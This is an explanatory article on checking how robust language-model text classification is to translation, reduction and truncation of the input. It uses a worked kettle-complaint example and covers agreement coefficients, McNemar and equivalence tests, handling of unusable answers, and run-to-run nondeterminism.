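# Robustness of language model text classification to translation, reduction and truncation of the input

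## How a language model labels a text, and what a robustness check changes

Text classification is the task of giving each text one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative, or delivery complaint or billing complaint. For most of the field's history, each task needed its own program and thousands of hand-labelled examples to train it. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, can classify texts without either. The analyst describes the labels in ordinary language and adds the text, and the model returns a label. But that label depends on everything in the input, and the same text can be given to the model in several forms: in its original language or in translation, whole or cut to fit a limit, with its body or as a title alone. A robustness check runs the model on two or more of these forms and compares the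 labels.

Researchers annotate speeches, posts and survey answers in this way. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reviewed 93 studies of the practice, 85 of which recommended it under at least some conditions. Other people use language models to screen abstracts for literature reviews or documents for lawsuits. In content moderation, the move to language models is recent. Google's Perspective API, long the standard tool for scoring toxic comments, ends service at the end of 2026, and in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) expect language models to replace it. Developers also use one model to label or grade the output of another, and the grader is usually called a model judge.

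### From letter to label

Take a letter to a shop that sells kitchen goods:

> Subject: Refund for order 4417
>
> On 3 March I ordered a kettle from your shop. It arrived nine days late. I could have lived with that, but the first time I boiled water in it the handle came off and I scalded my hand. I want my money back. R. Meyer

The shop wants one label per letter, for the main complaint. It first has to write instructions, the part of the input that lists the labels, defines them and explains how to answer. *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Törnberg, 2024) recommends building the instructions from a context, a question and constraints on the form of the answer. It also recommends keeping a codebook that defines each category, gives examples and explains how to label doubtful cases. Here the labels might be "delivery" (the goods came late, never came or broke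 on the way), "fault" (the goods do not work or are unsafe), "billing" (the shop charged the wrong amount) and "unclear" (the letter does not show what the main complaint is). Törnberg advises including an option like "unclear", since without one the model has to pick another label even when the text gives little evidence for it.

A model given definitions may still rely on the names of the labels. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, shuffled the definitions in three political codebooks so that each appeared under the name of a different category, then had the small open model Mistral-7B label 1,000 documents from each dataset. On news reports of US protests, 56% of the answers kept the original meaning of the names and 11% followed the definitions supplied. On sentences from party manifestos, with 49 possible labels, the shares were 30%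 and 3%. These results come from a small model and deliberately mismatched definitions, so they are weak evidence of how a frontier model treats a sensible codebook. But they show that a label's name can affect the model's answer, so a check that renames or translates "fault" might change which labels the model assigns even if the definition stays the same.

Before the model can process any of this, a tokenizer converts the characters into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, each with its own number. A common word is often a single token, while a rare word is often split into several. Developers usually make the vocabulary with a training procedure that starts from small units and keeps merging pairs that often occur together in a large body of text, until the vocabulary reaches the desired size (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026, *How Long Is a Piece of String?*). Because the training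 texts and procedures differ, tokenizers can split the same word differently. For example, "antidisestablishmentarianism" is five tokens in Grok's tokenizer and nine in that of the first Llama models. The common rule that a token is about 0.75 words is therefore only a rough guide. Roberts and colleagues measured only 0.35 to 0.45 words per token for words drawn at random from an English dictionary.

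Tokens matter to a robustness check because length limits are measured in them. Every model has a context limit, a maximum number of tokens for input and output together, and many pipelines set a lower limit to save money. The kettle letter is too short to reach either limit, but a court file may. Translation changes the number of tokens in a text, and so how close it comes to the limit. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, counted tokens for 2,009 English sentences and their professional translations, using among others the tokenizer that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o and kept for GPT-5. The same content took 1.57 times as many tokens in Hindi as in English and 5.01 times as many in Odia. A limit that just fits an English document would therefore fit about 64% of the Hindi version and a fifth of the Odia one. The increase is much smaller for European languages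 close to English, which take about 1.1 times as many tokens per character as English according to *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark. Where the ratio is high, an analyst who means to test only translation may also be testing truncation.

The model uses the tokens to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Annotators usually set the temperature, which controls how random the pick is, at or near zero, but identical inputs can still produce different labels across runs. The output is a string of characters. For the kettle letter, it may be "fault", "Fault.", or a paragraph that mentions the late delivery before concluding that the letter is about the handle.

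A parser, a small piece of ordinary code, has to turn that string into a label. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, write this step as ŷ = φ(ŝ), where ŝ is the model's output and φ maps any string either to one of the labels or to ⊥, a parse failure. The measured result therefore depends on φ as well as on the model. In their experiment, Llama 3.3 70B sorted 200 news articles into four topics, with five worked examples in the prompt. Their first parser failed on 76% of the answers and gave the model an F1 score (a measure that penalises both wrong assignments and missed ones) of 0.256. A corrected parser failed on 2% and gave 0.785. They explain that the first parser missed labels inside longer sentences, but this seems inconsistent with the code they print, which searches the whole string, so the exact size of the gap should be treated with some caution. Parsers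 can still cause such errors. If the model answers "Lieferung" for a German letter, a parser that looks only for "delivery" finds no label, and the code's failure is counted as the model's.

Pipelines also differ in how they handle answers that the parser cannot read. *Cookie-Bench* (2026), which sorts requests for web pages into 85 categories, queries the model again up to three times; fewer than 0.3% of the requests needed this. *SynthAVE* (2026), in which model judges mark product data as correct, incorrect or unknown, records an unreadable answer as "unknown". *TIPS* (2026), a study of how to detect ambiguous questions, counts it as an error. The choice affects a comparison of two versions of a text, because if parsing fails for both and each is recorded as "unknown", the label appears unchanged.

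### Accuracy and stability

Accuracy is the share of the model's labels that match the reference labels, which the analyst treats as correct, usually because human coders assigned them. Stability is the degree to which the model's labels stay the same across versions of the input. Measuring stability requires no reference labels, so it is easier than measuring accuracy, but it does not show whether the labels are correct.

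Suppose a shop has ten letters, each in English and in German, and four of them concern faults. A classifier that labels every letter "fault" never changes a label between the two languages, but it is only 40% accurate. For this reason, *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), which proposes a way of training models to give consistent answers, reports accuracy-type scores alongside agreement.

Real cases are subtler. Yue and Vance had Claude Haiku 5.5 label news comments for toxicity, using the question and definitions that human raters had received. When they had it label a sample of about 60,000 comments a second time, 2.4% of the flags changed. But Haiku makes much the same mistake every time, which is to flag non-toxic comments that use the word "you" often. It flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that contained no "you" and 51% of those with four or more, while a single human rater flagged 6%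 and 10%. This pattern is not rare. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4 and two open models of its time, each comparing the answer to a text with the answer to an altered version of it. In roughly 27% of the tests, the pair of answers passed even though the answer to the unaltered text was wrong.

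The opposite trap is an accuracy figure that does not move. Let a second classifier get eight of the ten letters right in each language, but miss letters 1 and 2 in English and letters 9 and 10 in German. Accuracy is 80% both times, and four labels out of ten have changed. In general, if the accuracies on the two versions are a₁ and a₂ and the same reference labels apply to both, the share c of changed labels satisfies

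|a₁ − a₂| ≤ c ≤ (1 − a₁) + (1 − a₂).

The upper bound holds because a label that is correct in both versions has not changed, so every changed label must be wrong in at least one version. If accuracy is 90% on both versions, the share of labels that changed can be anywhere from zero to a fifth.

*The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) measured this kind of cancelling in current models by placing about 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words before exam questions. GPT-4.1's average accuracy on the MMLU-Pro benchmark stayed at 78%, but its success rate on individual questions moved up or down by an average of 4.3 percentage points, with sampling noise subtracted. On the worst-affected tenth of the questions, it fell by nearly 20 points. GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models run without reasoning, but its success rate per question still moved by 1.4 to 4.9 points across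 four benchmarks, while its overall accuracy never shifted by more than 0.9.

The evidence is divided on whether stable models tend to be accurate. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), which reorders the options in multiple-choice questions, found a rank correlation of −0.95 between the rate of changed answers and accuracy. This is partly the arithmetic above, since an accurate model has little room to change, but the association persisted where that limit had no effect. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) found no clear relation on clinical questions. Gemma 2 gave consistent answers that were often wrong, while Llama 3.2 was the most accurate on most datasets but changed its answers more. With the model held fixed, *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) found prompts of similar accuracy with very different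 rates of changed labels. So stability may hint at accuracy in some settings, but it doesn't establish it. Törnberg calls a stability test a useful shortcut that needs no validation procedure. The test can show that labels are reproducible, but a user of Haiku who relied on it would have missed the problem with "you" entirely. His other advice, to validate against human labels every time, is sounder.

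### What each shift should do to the label

An input shift is a deliberate change to the form of the input. The versions of the kettle letter below differ from the original by translation, reduction to a minimal form (here the subject line) and truncation, which cuts the text at a fixed position regardless of what follows.

| Version | What reaches the model | Label it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Original form | The whole letter | fault |
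| Translation | Betreff: Erstattung für Bestellung 4417. Am 3. März habe ich in Ihrem Geschäft einen Wasserkocher bestellt. Er kam neun Tage zu spät. Damit hätte ich leben können, aber als ich zum ersten Mal Wasser darin kochte, brach der Griff ab und ich verbrühte mir die Hand. Ich möchte mein Geld zurück. R. Meyer | fault |
| Subject line only | Refund for order 4417 | unclear |
| Cut after two sentences | Subject: Refund for order 4417. On 3 March I ordered a kettle from your shop. It arrived nine days late. | delivery |

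The German letter contains everything that the English one does, so it should have the same label. Software engineers call this kind of check metamorphic testing. They state how the outputs for two related inputs should relate, then look for violations. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a film review in which "good" becomes "excellent". If the sentiment label changes, the tester can tell that something is wrong without knowing the correct label.

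That reasoning depends on the quality of the altered text. Cho and colleagues inspected 967 apparent violations by hand and judged 62% of them to be genuine faults of the model. The most common cause of the false alarms was the alteration itself. For example, a step meant to add a harmless misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul". Similarly, if a translation of the kettle letter rendered "scalded" as "annoyed", the label would change because of a translation error rather than a fault in the model.

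The two shortened versions need a different check because they have lost information, so a changed label may be correct. Cho and colleagues catalogue 191 expected relations, one of which is that removing sentences should not change the output. The kettle letter shows why this is unsafe as a general rule. The check should instead consider whether the remaining text is sufficient. For question answering, *Sufficient Context* (Joren and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in it. This definition does not require knowing the correct answer beforehand.

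The subject line fails that test. A customer may want a refund for any of the shop's reasons, so "unclear" is the correct label. If the model answers "fault", it matches the reference label for the full letter, but nothing in the subject line supports that answer. The model may have chosen it because most refund requests concern faults. A naive check would count the answer as correct. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) distinguishes a model's failure to use information in its context from a context that lacks the information, and only the first counts against the model.

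The truncated letter passes the test because "delivery" is a plausible label for two sentences about a late kettle, but it is the wrong label for the whole letter. A study of truncation usually needs the shortened text to support the original label, not just a plausible one. One way to check this is to have human coders label the shortened version without seeing the rest. Human labels can also change when context is removed. In Yue and Vance's data, a reply to a toxic comment was 2.48 times as likely to be rated toxic as other replies when raters saw each comment alone, and 3.36 times as likely when they also saw the comment it answered.

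### Changing the text or changing the instructions

All the versions in the table use the same instructions. Cho and colleagues make this a formal requirement. They treat an input as a pair, the text and the prompt that sets the task, and allow a transformation to change only the text. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), which presents a method for finding defects in codebooks, does the reverse. It keeps the model, decoding settings and documents fixed and revises only the codebook, so any change in performance must come from the wording of the categories. With either design, a changed label can be traced to its cause. If the shop translates the letter and the instructions together, it cannot tell which translation changed the label.

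Shortening the instructions, unlike shortening the text, can change what the labels mean. Suppose a customer writes to a shop about a kettle that cracked in the post. The shop's full instructions define "delivery" to include goods that break on the way, but its shortened instructions give only the four label names. A model that labels the same letter "delivery" with the definitions and "fault" without them has applied both sets of instructions correctly.

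## Counting and testing changed labels

The simplest result of a robustness check is the changed-label rate. For N texts, each in two versions,

c = (number of texts with different labels) / N.

The rate is easy to explain, but it can mislead when one label is rare. Suppose a moderation model labels 1,000 comments as abusive (positive) or not abusive (negative), first in the original language and then in translation.

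| | Translation positive | Translation negative |
|---|---|---|
| Original positive | 10 | 20 |
| Original negative | 20 | 950 |

Of the 1,000 labels, 40 changed, so c is 4% and the raw agreement, pₐ = 1 − c, is 96%. The model flagged 30 comments in the original language, but only 10 of them were still flagged after translation. Most of the agreement comes from the 950 comments that were negative both times.

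### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa compares the raw agreement with the agreement expected by chance, meaning the agreement if each version kept its share of each label but the labels had nothing to do with the texts:

κ = (pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), with pₑ = Σₖ pₖqₖ.

Here pₖ and qₖ are the shares of label k in the two versions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In the example, 3% of the labels are positive in each version, so pₑ = 0.03² + 0.97² = 0.9418 and κ is about 0.31. If half the comments had been positive and 20 labels had still changed in each direction, pₑ would be 0.5 and κ would be 0.92.

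The kappa paradox is high raw agreement with a low kappa. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports it for human coders in four datasets where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. Raw agreement was above 85% in each, while Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was below 0.45. With 100 texts per dataset, a single changed label could change alpha substantially.

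A common remedy is Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. For two labels, the chance term is pₑ = 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of positives. It is at most 0.5 and shrinks as a label becomes rarer. In the moderation example it is 0.058, so AC1 is 0.96, almost the same as the raw agreement.

The right figure depends on what the labels are for. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside kappa and alpha because a low coefficient may only reflect skewed labels. That is sensible, but the 0.31 here is more than an artefact, because the moderator cares about the flagged comments and two thirds of the flags disappeared. Kappa reflects this loss much more than AC1 does. If the only question is how many labels in the whole collection would change, the 4% is enough.

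Verbal grades for these coefficients are of little help. The popular Landis and Koch scale labels 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* reports that they acknowledged the bands were arbitrary. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, add that the scale does not suit AC1 and that kappas from datasets with different label shares are not comparable. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one pair of clinicians' ratings had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, so the same ratings would count as "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1.

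### More versions, missing labels and ordered labels

Cohen's kappa handles two versions. For r versions, such as a text in six languages, Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula with

pₐ = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ rᵢₖ(rᵢₖ − 1) / (r(r − 1)) and pₑ = Σₖ πₖ²,

where rᵢₖ is the number of versions in which text i received label k, and πₖ is the share of label k over all versions. In words, pₐ is the share of pairs of versions that agree, averaged over the texts.

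Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ.

Dₒ is the average distance between two labels of the same text, where a text with m labels counts m times. Dₑ is the average distance between two labels drawn from the whole collection. The analyst chooses the distance. For unordered labels, it is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ, and for numerical scores it is usually the squared difference. With complete, unordered labels, alpha and Fleiss' kappa are almost identical (both are 0.313 in the moderation example). Alpha has the advantage that it also works when some labels are missing, as long as a text has at least two labels.

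Gwet's AC2 extends AC1 to ordered labels by giving partial credit for near misses. Each pair of labels k and l gets a weight wₖₗ between 0 and 1, and

pₐ = Σₖₗ wₖₗpₖₗ and pₑ = [T / (q(q − 1))] Σₖ πₖ(1 − πₖ),

where pₖₗ is the share of texts with label k in one version and l in the other, q is the number of labels and T is the sum of all the weights. With more than two versions, pₐ is the average over all pairs of versions. If only identical labels get credit, AC2 becomes AC1. The usual quadratic weight is 1 minus the squared distance between the labels, divided by the squared length of the scale, so the result depends on which labels the analyst includes. *Inter- and Intra-Rater Reliability of a Standardized Infrared Thermographic Cellulite Severity Classification* shows the effect on a five-grade scale of which raters used only three grades. A difference of one grade earned a credit of 0.94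 on the full scale and 0.75 on the three grades in use.

| Coefficient | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two versions, unordered labels, no gaps |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more versions, unordered labels, no gaps |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of versions and any kind of label, with or without gaps |
| Gwet's AC2 | Ordered labels, two or more versions, especially if some labels are rare (AC1 if unordered) |

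These coefficients don't show the direction in which labels change. Suppose the moderation model had flagged 50 comments in the original language, then lost 40 of those flags in translation and gained none. That would be far more serious for a moderator than 20 changes each way, but kappa would barely differ, at 0.32 instead of 0.31. Analysts should report the table of counts alongside any coefficient.

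### Testing a change in accuracy

With reference labels, the analyst can count the texts that the model got right in one version and wrong in the other. Suppose a new example with 1,000 texts has the following counts.

| | Translation correct | Translation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original correct | 800 | 50 |
| Original wrong | 30 | 120 |

Accuracy falls from 85% to 83%. To test whether a drop of this size could be chance, McNemar's test uses only the texts whose correctness changed. If 50 texts were lost and 30 gained, the statistic is

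(50 − 30)² / (50 + 30) = 5.0,

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.025. That is the probability of an imbalance at least this large if losses and gains were equally likely. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend an exact version, which treats each changed text as the toss of a fair coin. The exact two-sided p-value is about 0.03.

Kübler and colleagues also warn against comparing the two accuracies as if they came from separate samples. The model labelled the same texts twice, so much of the luck in choosing the texts affects both accuracies equally and cancels. The standard error of the change is

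√(50 + 30 − (50 − 30)²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0089,

or 0.89 percentage points. Treating the versions as separate samples gives 1.64 points and a p-value of 0.22, and the analyst would miss the drop.

### Showing that a change is small

A drop in accuracy can be statistically significant but too small to matter, or large but not significant, so a claim of robustness needs an equivalence test. Before looking at the results, the analyst sets an equivalence margin, the largest change in accuracy that would not matter. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), tests the hypotheses that accuracy fell by at least the margin and that it rose by at least the margin. Both must be rejected to claim equivalence. At the 5% level, this happens when the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies within the margin in both directions.

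In the example, the interval is −2 ± 1.645 × 0.89, or about −3.5 to −0.5 points. The drop is therefore statistically significant and within a 5-point margin. It is not within a 2-point margin, because the data are compatible with a loss of 3 points.

The next table keeps the rates of change the same and varies only the number of texts.

| Texts | Lost / gained | McNemar's p | 90% interval, points | Within 5 points? | Within 2 points? |
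|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 / 3 | 0.48 | −6.6 to +2.6 | no | no |
| 1,000 | 50 / 30 | 0.025 | −3.5 to −0.5 | yes | no |
| 10,000 | 500 / 300 | below 0.001 | −2.5 to −1.5 | yes | no |

With 100 texts the difference is not significant, but the interval includes losses of more than 6 points. A finding of "no significant effect of translation" here would show only that the sample was small.

Such inconclusive results are common. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compared public test results for language models with those for compressed copies, which store their numbers less precisely to save memory. The same statistics apply when comparing results for two versions of a text. At a 2-point margin, 69% of the 1,398 comparisons in an older collection and 78% of the 309 in a newer one showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence. Singh also audited 16 published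 claims that compression had little or no effect on quality, and none came with a numerical margin set in advance.

Singh gives a formula for planning the sample. If d is the share of texts whose correctness changes and m is the margin, and the true difference is zero, the required number of texts is

N = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m².

For d = 8% and a 2-point margin, the formula gives 1,237 texts, which is meant to provide an 80% chance of showing equivalence. But the formula seems to contain an error, because the test can fail at either end of the margin and the value 0.842 allows for only one. The real chance is therefore about 60%. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 gives the intended 80% and raises the requirement to 1,713 texts. Halving the margin quadruples the requirement, and any true difference raises it further.

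The choice of margin is a judgement about consequences, and it varies between studies. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hida, Ribeiro and Yahata, 2026) used 2 points for screening research papers. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because this was about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) used 10 points for logic puzzles in English and Korean, and the models passed. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, solved 49.5% of the puzzles in English and 44.5% in Korean, a loss of about one correct answer in ten. A margin that wide may be adequate for a general comparison of languages, but few people who screen documents would accept it.

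*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, reports the tightest margin that the data support instead of choosing one. In the translation example, this is 2 + 1.47, or about 3.5 points. Publishing this number is useful because readers can compare it with their own margin.

### Errors by type and direction

Accuracy can pass an equivalence test even when the kind of errors has changed seriously. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 texts in the translation example have positive reference labels and 800 have negative ones.

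| | Reference positive (200) | Reference negative (800) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, then wrong | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Wrong, then correct | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Error rate, original | 30% | 11.25% | 15% |
| Error rate, translation | 50% | 8.75% | 17% |

After translation, the model misses half of the positive texts (false negatives) instead of 30%, with a 90% interval for the increase of about 15 to 25 points. Overall accuracy stays within the 5-point margin because only a fifth of the texts are positive and the model now labels fewer negative texts as positive (false positives). The translated version is much worse for a lawyer looking for relevant documents. Analysts should therefore report both error rates for each version and set the margin on the one that matters for the task.

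McNemar's test also works without reference labels if it compares the number of changes in each direction. Here 70 labels changed from positive to negative and 10 from negative to positive, so the statistic is 60²/80 = 45. Testing correctness on the same 80 texts gave 5.0. The larger value reflects a strong shift towards negative labels, much of which cancels out in accuracy because some changes corrected errors and others introduced them.

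Ordered labels, such as severity grades from 1 to 5, also need a measure of direction. The signed error is the model's grade minus the reference grade, and the signed change is the grade for the shifted text minus the grade for the original. If 100 texts out of 1,000 move up one grade and 100 move down one, the average signed change is 0. If all 200 move down one grade, it is −0.2. In both cases, the changed-label rate is 20% and the average size of the change, ignoring its sign, is 0.2 grades.

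Averages assume that the steps between grades are equal, which is often doubtful. It is safer to report the share of texts that moved up and the share that moved down. Geijer and colleagues describe the Svensson method, which, unlike Krippendorff's alpha, separates a systematic shift between two sets of ordered labels from random variation in individual cases. Its measure of relative position runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no overall shift.

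### Unusable answers

Some answers contain no valid label, and how the analyst counts them can determine the result. For example, a parser might find a label in every answer for 1,000 original texts but fail on the answers for 60 of their translations, while the other 940 labels stay the same. The changed-label rate is 0% if the analyst drops the 60 pairs and 6% if the analyst counts them as changes. Neither rate is wrong, but the first leaves out the failures and the second mixes them with changes from one valid label to another. It is therefore better to treat "unusable" as a separate outcome and report its share for each version of the text.

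Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs*, calculate agreement both without the unusable answers and with them counted as disagreements. They had 14 models label 1,350 financial news articles as positive or negative, five times each. Of the 94,500 answers, 1,921 (2.0%) were unusable. The paper prints 2.37%, apparently because its total excludes the two models with no unusable answers. The rate ranged from zero for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the largest Gemma 3 model to 6.2% for Phi-4-mini.

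Some of these answers were words such as "neutral" or "unsure". A model probably gives such answers more often for difficult texts, so dropping them leaves an easier sample. Krippendorff's alpha allows missing labels, but using it may not fully solve this problem. In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) randomly deleted up to half of the labels in simulated data. They found alpha almost unbiased, while Fleiss' kappa, which requires dropping every text with a missing label, was off by more than 20%. Because the deletions were random, this result does not show that alpha stays unbiased when a model fails mainly on hard texts or in one language.

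The parser may also have caused the unusable answers, as in Dwivedi and Soni's experiment, so an analyst should read a sample of them before attributing them to translation or truncation.

### Confidence intervals and many comparisons

The standard error formula above works for a change in accuracy. For kappa, alpha or the F1 score, the paired bootstrap is simpler. The analyst draws N texts at random from the N texts in the sample, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst keeps each text's labels from all versions together, calculates the statistic on this new sample and repeats the procedure, often 1,000 to 10,000 times. The middle 90% of the results form a 90% interval.

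The bootstrap has to keep the labels of each text together. Zapf and colleagues found that an established bootstrap for Krippendorff's alpha, which separates them, produced intervals that were too narrow. With 100 texts, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 60% of the time. Intervals from the version described here contained it close to 95% of the time, particularly with 200 texts. When texts come in groups, such as comments from the same thread, the analyst should draw whole groups instead of single texts.

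A study of many models and languages also needs a correction for the number of tests. Six models in seven languages make 42 comparisons with the original. Even if translation had no effect, about two would be significant at the 5% level, and the probability of at least one would be 88% if the tests were independent. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/42, the next with 0.05/41 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Equivalence tests need a correction if the analyst picks out the languages that passed, but not if the claim is that every language passed, because a single failure would refute that claim.

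Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, uses paired bootstrap intervals and Holm's method, and counts a change as "harm" or "help" only if it is at least 5 points and significant after correction. The 5-point minimum keeps a trivial change from counting as a finding just because the sample is large. However, Arjmandi calls any change estimated at less than 5 points "neutral", regardless of its confidence interval. One "neutral" result is a gain of 2.7 points with a 95% interval from −7.3 to +12.7, which is inconclusive and would fail an equivalence test with a 5-point margin.

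### Three summary scores

Nemkova, Adhikari and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP*, propose three scores that each summarize a multilingual check in a single number. They calculated these scores for six models prompted in several languages to detect human rights violations in posts and news reports.

The Language Robustness Score (LRS) is 1 − σ/μ, where μ is the mean of the F1 scores across languages and σ is their standard deviation. The Language Stability Score (LSS) is the share of languages for which McNemar's test finds no significant difference from English. Calibration Deviation (CD) is the average over L languages of the gap between the false-positive rate (FPR) and the false-negative rate (FNR):

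CD = (1/L) Σ |FPR − FNR|.

High values are good for the LRS and LSS, and low values are good for CD.

| Model | LRS | LSS | CD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Flash-2.0 | 0.986 | 0.67 | 0.021 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 0.979 | 0.17 | 0.144 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.964 | 0.00 | 0.064 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.960 | 0.67 | 0.033 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.918 | 0.17 | 0.391 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.740 | 0.00 | 0.421 |

DeepSeek-V3 looks very stable by the LRS and completely unstable by the LSS, where it ties with Mistral-7B. These results are compatible because the LRS depends on how far apart the F1 scores are, and for DeepSeek-V3 their standard deviation is only 3.6% of their mean. The LSS counts how many differences from English are detectable, however small they are. Each dataset had 1,000 texts, enough for a 2-point drop to be significant, as in the translation example. The LSS also compares languages only with English,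 so if the other languages agreed with each other and only English differed, the LSS could be 0 while the LRS stayed high.

The LSS also depends heavily on sample size. At fixed rates of change, McNemar's statistic grows in proportion to the number of texts. Suppose every language behaved as in the translation example, with 5% of the texts lost and 3% gained. The expected LSS would be roughly 0.9 with 100 texts, 0.4 with 1,000 and 0 with 10,000, even though the model behaved the same way each time. The LRS would hardly change. A researcher could make any model look stable on the LSS by testing it on few texts.

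The LSS also does not measure how many labels change. If 150 texts out of 1,000 become wrong and another 150 become right, McNemar's statistic is 0 and the language counts as stable, even though at least 30% of the labels changed. If 10 texts become wrong and none become right, the result is significant and the language counts as unstable, even if no other label changed. The LRS also misses changes that cancel out, and it can stay high when classification fails in one language. If F1 scores are 0.80 in five languages and 0.60 in a sixth, the LRS is still about 0.90.

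Nemkova and colleagues conclude that the effect of the instruction language is "statistically detectable yet operationally negligible" in the better models. The small spread in F1 makes this plausible for overall performance. But they set no margin for what counts as negligible, so their tests cannot support that judgement.

A more basic problem with Calibration Deviation is that it does not measure change between languages. A model with 5% false positives and 45% false negatives in every language is consistent but gets a poor CD of 0.40, whereas a model with 10% of each in English and 40% of each in Burmese gets a perfect 0. The published values also do not seem to follow from the formula. Nemkova and colleagues report a false-positive rate of about 4% and a false-negative rate of about 45% for GPT-4.1-mini. If these are averages over the languages, its CD must be at least 0.41, but their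 table lists 0.033.

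## Variation between repeated runs and equivalent wordings

If 4% of labels change after translation, but two runs on the original texts also differ on 4% of the labels, translation may have had no effect. The analyst therefore needs a repeat-run baseline, the changed-label rate when the identical input is run again. It also helps to know how many labels change when someone rewords the instructions without changing their meaning.

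### Why identical inputs can get different labels

The temperature T controls how software turns the model's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. A token with score zᵢ gets the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose that at T = 1 a model labels the kettle letter "fault" with a probability of 60% and "delivery" with a probability of 40%. Two runs will then differ 48% of the time. At T = 0.1, the probability of "fault" rises to 98% and two runs differ about 3% of the time. At T = 0, where the formula would divide by zero, the software picks the token with the highest score, so in theory the label never changes.

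In practice, the output sometimes varies between repeated runs because of rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two fours first gives 1,230 + 8, which rounds to 1,240.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the order of the additions varies. A server processes requests that arrive together as a batch, and the batch size affects how the software splits up its sums. The same letter can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how many other people are using the server. The lab points out that the usual operations in a running language model do not depend on the unpredictable order in which parallel processor cores finish, although this is a popular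 explanation for the variation. When the lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times without changing the batch, the results were identical.

The lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab substituted operations whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. The substitutes are slower. In a separate speed test, even their faster version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard operations.

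Rounding has fewer chances to change a short label than a longer text such as a biography. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how token probabilities fluctuated in four small models when the other requests in the batch changed. The fluctuations were considerable for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 and 1. At temperature zero, such a fluctuation changes a one-word label only if the two most likely labels have nearly equal probabilities. A model that reasons before it answers is more vulnerable, because an early difference can change the rest of the reasoning. *M-GATE* notes that accuracy varies most between runs for reasoning models.

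Analysts can't always choose the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) points out that GPT-5 doesn't let users set it. Providers may also update a model without changing its name. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. An analyst who runs the original texts in one month and the translations in another could mistake the effect of an update for an effect of translation.

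### How often labels change between runs

Megahed and colleagues ran their 14 models five times on the financial news articles at temperature zero. According to their abstract, the models gave the same label in all five runs for 90–98% of the articles, but in the detailed results five of the 14 models are below 90%. The figures range from 98.4% for the largest Gemma 3 model to 76.2% for the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model. The two DeepSeek-R1 models, which reason at length before answering, were the least consistent, though both are also small. Unusable answers counted as disagreement, which lowered the figures for models such as Phi-4-mini.

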